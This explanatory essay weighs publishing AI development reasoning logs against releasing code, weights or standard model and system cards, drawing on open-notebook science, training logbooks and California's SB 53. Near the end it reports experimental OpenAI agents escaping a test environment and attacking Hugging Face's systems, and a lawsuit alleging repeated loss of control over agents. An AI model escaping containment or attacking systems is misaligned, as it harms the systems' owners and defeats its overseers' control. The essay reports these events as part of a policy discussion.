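# Publishing the reasoning behind AI development without the code

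## What a development reasoning log records and what it leaves out

A company that builds an AI model makes many decisions, such as which data to train it on and whether a disappointing test result matters. A reasoning log is a dated record of those decisions, including the options the staff considered, the evidence they used and the reasons they gave. A company can publish such a log and still keep the model and its source code private. Few developers have tested whether the public could then rely on the log in place of access to the system itself. Almost every raw development log that developers have published so far came with code or model files, so most of the evidence about publishing reasoning alone comes from edited company documents and from other fields.

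### An invented entry

The entry below is invented. It describes no real company or model.

> This invented log entry is dated 14 March and covers the pathogen filter for the main training run. The filter removes documents about dangerous pathogens before training. We trained two small test models, one on filtered data and one on everything. On our general-knowledge benchmark, the filtered model got 61% and the other got 63%. We could keep the filter, loosen it and test again (nine days), or drop it. We are dropping it because two points is too much to give up. R.K. disagrees. She thinks the gap could be noise and wants to test a looser filter first. We discussed this and the decision stands. We will release the model from the main run in June.

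The staff wrote this entry on the day of the decision, before anyone knew how the June model would behave, so nobody could have slanted it to fit the result. The entry is part of a decision journal, which is a reasoning log that people write as they make decisions, before they know the outcomes.

Suppose the company writes a page for the June release that includes the sentence "We trained without a topic filter because our tests showed that filtering reduced general performance." This is a design rationale, an account of why the builders made a system one way and not another. It may be accurate, but it omits R.K. and the nine-day option.

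*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) notes that software engineers have no standard definition of a design rationale. It cites one definition, from Rogers and colleagues, that includes the decision problem, the alternative solutions and the arguments for or against them. Another, from Zhao and colleagues, requires only a solution and the arguments about it. The paper itself defines a rationale as a set of one or more arguments, DR = {A₁, …, Aₙ}, attached to each problem P and decision D. In the invented entry, P is whether to filter, D is to drop the filter, A₁ is the two-point loss and A₂ is R.K.'s point about noise. Under Zhao's definition, a company could publish a complete rationale without mentioning the looser filter. Under the paper's definition, one argument is enough, so the company could also leave out A₂.

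An incident diary is a running record of how failures were discovered, what caused them and how they were fixed. Each entry is an incident report. If a user got dangerous laboratory instructions out of the released model in August, the entry would start with that discovery and work back to 14 March. The writers would know much more about the filter's importance than the team did in the spring, which would help them find the cause but make it harder to reconstruct what the team thought at the time.

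Any of these records can reach the public raw or edited. Scientists traditionally keep laboratory notebooks in permanent ink on bound pages so that nobody can secretly alter them, and a few keep an open notebook, which they publish online as they write it, including the data and failed experiments. A company is more likely to publish an edited version that redacts, or removes, passages its lawyers or security staff want kept private. Much of the reasoning that AI companies now release is in edited documents like these, such as risk reports in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose. A company can also publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint of a private text, which it can later use to prove that nobody has changed the text, but not that the text was true.

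Even the raw entry has gaps. It omits the number of questions in the benchmark, probably because everyone on the team knew it. Whether the two-point gap could be noise, as R.K. objected, depends partly on that number. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points (treating the two models' answers as independent), so a two-point gap means very little. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and R.K.'s objection looks weak, unless results also vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

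The log also omits the filter's settings, and filters vary widely in how much data they keep. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares common filters with the unfiltered pool of web text. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the data, a filter against repetitive text kept 45.3%, and a dataset made by removing duplicates and low-quality pages kept 2.1%. Those filters sort by language and quality rather than by subject, but a reader who sees only the word "filter" in a log likewise can't tell how much data was removed.

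Gaps like these are normal in software. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argues that the primary aim of programming is for the programmers to build a theory of how their program solves the problem, and that producing the program is secondary. Much of that theory is never written down. In two surveys and eleven interviews, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine found that developers spent great effort exploring code and interrupting teammates to recover knowledge that existed only in people's memories. Readers of a published log can't ask the developers for what it leaves out.

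### Code, data, weights and queries

Training data is the text and other material that a model learns from. Training code is the source code that prepares the data and trains the model, and it would include the pathogen filter. Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can run, test and alter the model. A person with query access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any chatbot user does.

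*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access for auditors. "Black-box" access means querying the model. "White-box" access means full access to the weights and the model's inner activity, with the freedom to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data, documentation and internal test results, and would include a reasoning log. Usage is not settled, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts source code under white-box access, so plain names for the materials are safer.

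*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors might interview staff and see internal records such as board minutes, approval emails, decision logs and records of computing use. A high-access review is an assessment of a company by outsiders who have permission to see non-public records.

### Checking the entry

The table shows how well a suspicious reader could check each of five claims in the invented entry with only the kind of access named at the top of the column.

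| Claim | Log alone | Query access | Weights | Code and data | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team dropped the filter | No | A hint, if the model knows about pathogens | A stronger hint, from further training and probing | Yes, if they are the code and data of the actual run | Yes, from the run's settings |
| The score fell by two points | No, beyond a judgement of plausibility | No, since the test models are not public | Only with the weights of both test models | Yes, by training both test models again | Yes, from the original results |
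| The two points were the reason | No | No | No | Seldom | In part, from messages and interviews |
| The team heard R.K.'s dissent | No | No | No | No | In part, from messages and from R.K. |
| The released model came from this run | No | No | In part: they can be matched to the public service, but not to the run | In part, since a rerun gives a similar model | Yes, if records trace the model from run to release |

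Training data would settle the claim about the filter most directly, because a reader could search it for the documents that the filter is supposed to remove. Querying the model gives weaker evidence, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens may have had no training data about them, or the company may have trained it to refuse. Someone with the weights can test the model further by training it a little more, which, as Casper and colleagues explain, can bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove.

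A well-informed reader of the log can at least ask whether the two-point loss is plausible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a real experiment in filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data. The filtering that removed most of that knowledge lowered average general-knowledge scores by less than one percentage point. Two points is high by comparison, and a reader who knew this would want an explanation. The log alone isn't enough to settle the question, so somebody has to repeat the comparison or read the original results.

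If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can test one part of the claim about the released model by running those weights privately and comparing the outputs with those of a commercial service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 services gave outputs with a different distribution from those of Meta's own weights. Their test detected a typical distortion about 77% of the time, using an average of ten samples per prompt.

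Partial substitution is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that answers each request with a cheaper model with probability ρ and with the advertised one otherwise. A small ρ still saves the provider money and leaves most responses genuine. The auditor must also avoid accusing honest providers whose ordinary technical choices change the outputs, so the paper caps false alarms at 10% for every honest service it examines. Detection is even harder for users who can only send queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that dishonest providers could recognise test questions and answer only those with the advertised model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that even without dishonesty, routine changes by a provider can break the link between a model's name and what is running. All these methods connect a service to a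 model, but connecting the model to the decision of 14 March requires the code and data, or the company's own records.

The claims about the reason and the dissent are different in kind. A second team could drop the same filter because the main run had to start on Monday, and its code and weights could be identical to the first team's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, but even a perfect reproduction would not contain the reason. Programmers have the same problem with their own software. When researchers asked professional developers for hard-to-answer questions about code, 179 of them supplied 371, and questions about intent and rationale were among the most frequent, even though the developers could read the code. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have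 documentation too, since it can show why developers chose one design over another.

A log explains why a company built what it did, which weights and code seldom show, but it gives readers no way to confirm the explanation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) uses a phrase from Smith, McKenzie and Jones, "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", to describe any evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show. An auditor with access to internal records can do better by comparing the log entry with that week's messages and talking to R.K. But the auditor also has to establish that the company has left out nothing important, such as objections from other engineers, who may have shared R.K.'s view. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

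### Trust and warranted trust

People might read the invented log, like its candour and trust the company more. Whether they should is a separate question, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes the two. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she argued that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost them to his fraud, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. A campaign for more trust would have helped the parents but made things worse for the investors. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", and on her view trustworthiness therefore comes first. The trust she recommends is warranted trust, which rests on evidence that the trusted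 party is reliable.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception, and that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". A team that expected publication might well soften R.K.'s objection or leave it out. O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on it. Readers who have only the log cannot do both for any of the five claims.

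Handing over the code and weights does not clearly pass that test either. O'Neill added in a 2009 lecture that evidence of trustworthiness must be usable by people who are not experts, and few members of the public could search a training set or retrain a test model. Everyone else would have to rely on someone who could, and would need reasons to trust that person.

There are four main positions on what developers should offer instead of just asking for trust. One is that they should publish their reasoning, including failures and dissents, because code would not show outsiders how a company makes its decisions. Supporters of model cards (short standard documents on a model's use, performance and limits) and of the longer system cards that accompany a release prefer a fixed set of headings, so that readers can compare companies and notice what is missing. Advocates of open release want the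 code, data and weights made public, so that anyone with the skill can test a claim without asking the company's permission. Brundage and colleagues hold that many important details should stay confidential, and that independent experts should examine them in private and publish their conclusions.

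## The case for publishing reasoning, from open notebooks to training logbooks

If the invented company published the weights of its June model, most people could do nothing with them. In 2022 Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI wanted to use it but said few research labs had the equipment to run it, according to the news item *GPT-Free*. Even a lab with enough computers would find nothing in the weights about an option the developers rejected. A journalist or a civil servant could learn about the looser filter by reading the entry of 14 March.

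The log is easy to read, but more importantly, it shows how the company makes decisions. People who have to decide whether to rely on an AI company want to know what its staff do when a safety measure makes the model worse, or when a colleague objects. The weights result from many such decisions, and the company will probably replace them within a year. Its habits are likely to last longer, so outsiders could learn more about the next model from a year of candid entries than from the current weights. Particular people would also know whether the entries are true. If the company wrote that R.K. had agreed to drop the filter, she could contradict it.

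Safety gives developers another reason to prefer the log. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can train away the safeguards. Nobody can run a log, so the company could explain why it dropped the filter even if it thought the June model too dangerous to release. It would still have to redact some entries. A list of the pathogen documents that slipped past the filter would help someone planning an attack, and a description of a new training method would help a competitor. But the reason given in the invented entry, that two points was too much to give up, would help neither.

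Meta published the training logbook and code for its OPT language models, but researchers had to apply for the weights of the largest, OPT-175B (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) gives preventing misuse as one reason for restricting the model to noncommercial research.

### Open notebooks in chemistry

Chemists were publishing their full working records well before AI developers did. In September 2006 Jean-Claude Bradley, a chemist at Drexel University, coined the term "open-notebook science" in a blog post. He wanted the laboratory notebook to be public online and findable through common search engines, with everything the researchers had used to reach their conclusions "equally available to the rest of the world". The slogan was "no insider information". The notebook had to include failed and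 ambiguous experiments, because outsiders cannot tell how a group works from its successes alone.

Bradley's own project, UsefulChem, made and screened possible malaria drugs. Some of the work used the Ugi reaction, which joins four ingredients into one molecule. For a paper on improving that reaction, the chemists analysed three batches of product, from experiments 99, 203 and 206, and linked each spectrum (a measurement that helps identify a compound) to the notebook page for its batch. A chemist who doubted a spectrum could open the page and read how the team had made that batch.

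In the Open Notebook Science Challenge, which began in September 2008, students competed for a monthly prize of $500 by measuring how well organic compounds dissolve in liquids other than water. By February 2014, researchers and students at four or more institutions had produced over 7,672 measurements, which the organisers wanted for models that predict solubility. If one of those values looks wrong, a chemist can read the notebook page to see what the student did and perhaps find the mistake, which the table alone would not allow.

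Practitioners do not count a notebook as open if its owner publishes only selected pages or delays publication. By that standard, a redacted company log is partly open at best. But full openness has drawbacks that an AI company would recognise. Scientists fear that rivals will use their results first, and putting a discovery online counts as disclosure, which can rule out a patent.

### Redfield's notebook and "arsenic life"

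In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow on arsenic in place of phosphorus, and had built arsenic into its DNA. The report startled biologists because all known organisms use phosphorus in the backbone of their DNA. Within days, Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, posted a long criticism on her blog. She argued that although the team had added no phosphorus to the growth medium, it contained enough as an impurity to explain the growth. She also thought the team had not cleaned the DNA well enough to rule out stray arsenic from the surrounding liquid.

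Redfield then obtained the bacteria and in 2011 began blogging about her attempts to grow them. They grew poorly in the published medium, and she described how she changed it. Readers could follow her reasons and suggest improvements before any paper existed. In her experiments, arsenic did not help the cells grow when phosphorus was scarce. Collaborators at Princeton University purified DNA from the cells, tested it with a mass spectrometer and detected no arsenic bound into it. The group published these results in *Science* in 2012, alongside a paper from a second team that also found the bacterium needed phosphorus. *Science* retracted the original paper in 2025, over its authors' objections.

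Redfield discussed all her results on the blog but did not put her raw laboratory notebook online. Readers could judge whether her experiments made sense and whether her conclusions followed from the results she described, but they could not check those results against the original records. In December 2010, Redfield had found the weak points in the arsenic claim by reading the published account, but she needed the bacteria to settle it. Similarly, someone who has only an AI company's log can find weak points in the company's claims but cannot settle whether they are true.

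### The BLOOM chronicles

BigScience, a research workshop launched by the AI company Hugging Face, came close to Bradley's practice. It started training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer on 11 March 2022. During the run, BigScience (2022) told the public where to follow it and gave an email address for questions. BigScience kept its charts up to date and copied a log file of the raw output to a public site once an hour. The engineers also kept "chronicles", running notes on what went wrong and what they tried.

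Their chronicle for an earlier model, with 13 billion parameters, is very detailed. As a model trains, engineers watch its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In the summer of 2021, the loss jumped from about 2.8 to 8.7 within 20 training steps and took about 500 steps to recover. The engineers wrote that they had discussed the jump and had no definitive answer. In August, a faulty GPU (one of the chips that do the training) crashed the run while nobody was watching. The scheduling software then started the next job on the same machine, and that job crashed too. An outsider with only the finished weights would have almost no way to learn about either episode.

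A worse failure followed. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the team spent several months on a model with 104 billion parameters whose loss kept rising out of control. The team blamed FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and cannot hold anything above about 65,500. The product of 250 and 250 is 62,500, which fits, but 260 times 260 is 67,600, which overflows. For BLOOM, the team switched to BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a far wider range of numbers with less precision. BLOOM's code shows the choice of BF16, but not the months of failed training that persuaded the team to make it.

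The main run went much better. One or two GPUs failed each week, and because the engineers saved a copy of the model every three hours, a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average. Over three and a half months those crashes add up to between 23 and 45 hours, or less than 2% of the run. Several other problems, including a software deadlock and full disks, stopped training for five to ten hours at a time. The team had allowed for downtime when it chose the size of the model, and the run finished on schedule.

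### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

Meta had a harder time with OPT-175B, which it trained between November 2021 and January 2022 on 992 GPUs. Its engineers took turns on call and kept a 114-page logbook. Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. The engineers removed more than 100 machines from service during the run.

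Published figures allow a rough estimate of the time lost. The run needed about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and each GPU managed up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that speed the training would have taken

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

which is about 34 days. The run took 63 calendar days, counting both the first and the last, although Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, has given the training time as 56 days. So between 39% and 46% of the time went on halts, repeated work and running below top speed.

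Some of the repeated work came from trouble with the loss. OPT-175B kept its weights in FP16, in which very small numbers can round to zero. To prevent this, the training software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor, which it adjusted during training to avoid overflow. The engineers noticed that when the loss shot up, the factor tended to crash to zero. They would go back to a saved copy of the model in which the factor was still at least 1, lower the learning rate (which controls how far each step changes the weights) and restart training.

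During the run, they also replaced the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, with a simpler one, but switched back when progress stalled. Early on, they had lowered a cap on the effect of any one training step from 1.0 to 0.3.

Because of these repairs, a researcher who ran Meta's code on the original learning-rate schedule would not reproduce OPT-175B. The plan was for the rate to climb for 2,000 steps and then fall steadily to a tenth of its peak, but the engineers cut it by hand several times. The researcher could not work out these changes from the weights.

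The paper itself charts the learning rate actually used, describes the main changes in about a page, and refers readers to the logbook for exact details. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier papers left out mid-run changes because their authors could not afford to test each one separately. Researchers are expected to show that a choice they report in a paper helped, whereas an engineer on call can just note in the logbook that someone tried a change overnight and the loss fell.

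The logbook also puts the paper's carbon estimate in context. Zhang and colleagues estimate that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a seventh of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3. In a footnote, they add that total emissions were roughly twice as high when they included trial runs, smaller models and downtime. They hoped the logbook would show readers the gap between a theoretical estimate and the emissions of the whole project.

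Engineers can learn more from the OPT and BLOOM records by reading them together. Both teams had trouble with FP16, and the BLOOM team had a smooth run after it gave the format up. This is weaker evidence against FP16 than an experiment would be, since the BLOOM team had also added a stabilising layer and used different data. Still, it is a useful clue that engineers could not have got from the finished models alone.

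Some of what first appeared in logbooks now appears in ordinary papers. Meta later reported 419 failures in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, roughly one every three hours. Readers can learn from such a total how often machines broke, but not how the engineers responded.

### The restart of SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports "only show what worked and apply a bit of rosy retrospection". It is a long account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team planned to train it on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After 1 trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than expected, and the team eventually abandoned the run and started again.

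*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises the cause. The engineers had split the model's large tables of numbers across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Before training starts, each GPU fills its share of a table with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A bug gave every GPU the same seed, so their random numbers were not independent. The model still learned, but less well. The engineers fixed the bug by adding each GPU's identifying number to the seed.

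Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) announced the finished model in July as a fully open release, nearly four months before the playbook came out. The model's weights come from the corrected run. The fix is part of one unremarkable line in the corrected code. A programmer might find the edit in the version history, but the edit alone would not show that the team lost a trillion tokens of training to the bug. The playbook also shows that the team noticed a fault that produced no error message and gave up a large amount of work to fix it. More information of that kind would help people decide whether to rely on a developer.

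Hugging Face wrote the playbook afterwards, however. In the introduction, the writers say they tried to present "an organized story" and avoided listing everything they did. One passage gives early 2026 as the time of writing, so they have also revised the text since October 2025. The playbook is therefore closer to a collection of incident reports and design rationales than to a decision journal, and readers cannot tell which mistakes the writers left out.

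A much smaller project has published something nearer to a journal. The *AdamC-100k post-mortem* (2026) covers a planned run of 100,000 steps with a new optimiser. The project had written down the settings in advance. Nine hours in, the error on a held-out test had levelled off between 10.3 and 11.4, whereas an earlier model had got below 7.2 at the same point and was still improving. The project's owner stopped the run, and the post-mortem was finished within about an hour, which left little time to forget the original plan or tidy up the story.

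### Logs without code

These examples support publishing logs alongside other materials better than they support publishing logs alone. Bradley's notebooks included the raw data. BigScience released its models and code as well as notes from its weekly meetings, and Hugging Face released SmolLM3. Marin's run reports, such as *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, also come from an openly developed language model project. Meta restricted the weights of OPT-175B, the largest model in its series, but anyone could download the code and the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues did not expect readers to rely on the notes alone, and they describe the code as "the final source of truth" for many details that the paper might have left out.

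BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance, is the closest thing to a test of publishing only a training log. Bloomberg kept the weights private, but its 2023 paper on the model included an appendix about the course of the training. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists that appendix among the public training logbooks, alongside those for BLOOM and OPT-175B. Other engineers can learn from it how the team diagnosed its problems, but they can't check the account against the model, and because the appendix is part of a finished paper, they are reading an edited version. The case shows that a company can publish this kind of record while keeping its model private, but it doesn't show that outsiders can rely on the record.

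The known readers of these logs have mostly wanted to train models themselves. ML Engineering recommends logbooks as one of the best sources for learning to handle unstable training, and *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, uses the OPT-175B logbook to teach students about large training runs. Meta AI hoped that newcomers to the field would benefit from details "not easily captured in published papers". nharada, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called the unpublished tricks in the logbook "the true secret sauce", and another reader there concluded that teams probably swap algorithms mid-run more often than they report. This is good evidence that the logs contain useful information, and it also suggests why a company with competitors might refuse to publish one.

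The failures in these logs were also fairly easy to admit. Few people will think worse of Meta because a GPU broke, and engineers tend to admire a team that finds a subtle bug. The entry of 14 March would be harder to publish, because if someone used the June model to get dangerous laboratory instructions, a lawyer could quote the line about two points in court. BigScience, Meta and Hugging Face have shown that developers will publish candid notes about their engineering problems, but it is much less certain that a company would be as candid about overruling R.K.

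## The case for standard documents such as model cards and system cards

A free-form log has no required contents, so a company can leave out an internal objection and nobody outside will notice. Supporters of standard documents see this as the log's main weakness. If every developer had to fill in the same headings, including "biological risk", a company that had never tested a model for help with dangerous pathogens would have to say so or leave the section visibly blank. A journalist or regulator would then know what to ask about, though the gap would not prove the model was dangerous.

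Fixed headings also make companies easier to compare. Meta's and BigScience's engineers each kept notes in their own way, so anyone comparing how the two teams handled a particular risk would have to read both sets. With standard documents, they could turn to the same heading in each. Definite statements are also easier to enforce. If a company publishes a claim that it tested a model for a certain danger before release, a court can find out whether it did. An engineer's note that a filter is probably not worth the trouble doesn't commit the company to anything.

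### From model cards to risk reports

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a template with nine headings. Under some of them, the developer has to give reasons as well as facts.

| Heading | What the developer reports | What the developer explains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Nothing |
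| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Nothing |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | How it identified these factors, and why it tested the ones it did |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and any cut-off scores | Why it chose them |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and how it prepared them | Why it chose them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a basic outline | The same, if possible |
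| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Nothing |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and possible harms | How it dealt with them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues filled in an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The results by group showed that the program was unusually likely to misclassify older men as smiling, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

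Most of the reasons in the right-hand column are about testing. The invented company would have to explain why it tested the June model on its general-knowledge benchmark, but no heading requires it to explain why it trained the model without a pathogen filter. It could discuss the filter under "ethical considerations", or just write a sentence there about the general risk of misuse.

A model card describes a model by itself, but most people use models inside products that have their own filters and monitoring. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine that can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. System cards therefore also cover the safeguards around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long ones that include safety tests, some by outside groups. Companies use the name inconsistently, though. Meta has published 22 system cards that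 mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalents "transparency notes".

System cards sometimes give reasons for important decisions. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained that it had decided to apply its stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The same card covers training data only briefly. It mentions filtering for quality and safety, but not how much data OpenAI removed or any alternatives the staff considered.

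Risk reports, such as those Anthropic published in 2026, contain more argument than system cards. A developer can list test results in a system card and let readers draw their own conclusions, but in a risk report it has to connect the results to a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. The developer usually describes a way the model could cause serious harm, gives evidence that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that safeguards would stop it, and then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can challenge any of these steps. But the developer is defending a conclusion it has already reached, and it can leave out arguments its staff made against that conclusion.

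### How developers fill in the forms

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had cards. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, so developers may benefit from writing good cards.

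*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Advice on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. This undermines the argument that standard documents make omissions visible, because readers can't look for an empty section when each developer chooses its own sections. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, while about 65% discussed safety evaluation, often superficially.

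*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared model cards with what experts think they should contain. The researchers used 26 sets of ethical guidelines and other documents to list 43 things that a developer ought to explain. The model card template covers 20 of them. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 between them, and five cards for trending models covered 11.

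Much of the missing information would help a reader follow a developer's decisions. The guidelines often discuss trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, but none of the ten cards explained any. The review also looked for traceability, meaning a record of how a developer built a model and where its data came from. Neither the cards nor the three templates it studied covered where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed its training data. For changes to a model, the cards gave only version numbers and dates. Ten cards are too few to describe the whole industry, but the gaps in the templates don't depend on which cards were sampled. A developer could fill in every section of a model card and still leave out the trade-off in the 14 March entry between a safer model and two points on a benchmark.

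### The Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to compare companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has run since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled the information on the other six.

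The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and the team suspects that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being more capable.

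The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Changes to the Index itself, rather than greater secrecy, account for part of the drop. The team rewrote many indicators, added four new companies, and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes, made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

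Mamirov and colleagues got a very different result for xAI, scoring it about 80% and placing it among the leaders. They used language models to do the scoring and gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, whereas about a third of the Index's points are for data and other resources. They also looked at newer xAI documents. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on which questions the scorers consider important.

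### Late and missing cards

Several companies have released models without the usual documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told reporters that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

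Journalists and researchers noticed these gaps quickly because they expected the cards, which supports the case for standard documents. They don't expect companies to publish decision journals, so they wouldn't complain if one were late. Still, Google and xAI released their cards after people were already using the models, and OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

### What the law requires and who reads it

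Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy such a model. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report must include the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. All of this except the kinds of output would fit under the first two headings of a model card.

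Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and a framework for managing it. Glassman notes in *California's SB 53* that they may redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain the redactions and keep the removed text for at least five years.

The law gives these documents some force. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law also forbids "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). Legislators softened the bill before it passed, adding an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million, according to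 the California Assembly's analysis. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they also have a reason to promise very little in them.

Reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency office. The National Law Review gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public will get only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

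California's SB 53 faced an early test in July 2026, when experimental AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, also argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

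California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations.

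The suit supports the idea that the authorities can hold a company to what it publishes. But its title page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to assurances in any format, so a company could face the same kind of suit over a misleading diary. According to the complaint, the state is still struggling to get detailed records of the incidents, which it would need to compare OpenAI's assurances with what happened.

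New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their key design choices and the "rationale and assumptions" behind them. If the invented company sold its June model in Europe, it would probably have to explain why it trained the model without a pathogen filter. However, it would give this explanation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and they would have to protect the company's confidential information. The public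 gets a summary of the training data instead.

This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since August 2026. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act also requires a record of certain decisions about trade-offs. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

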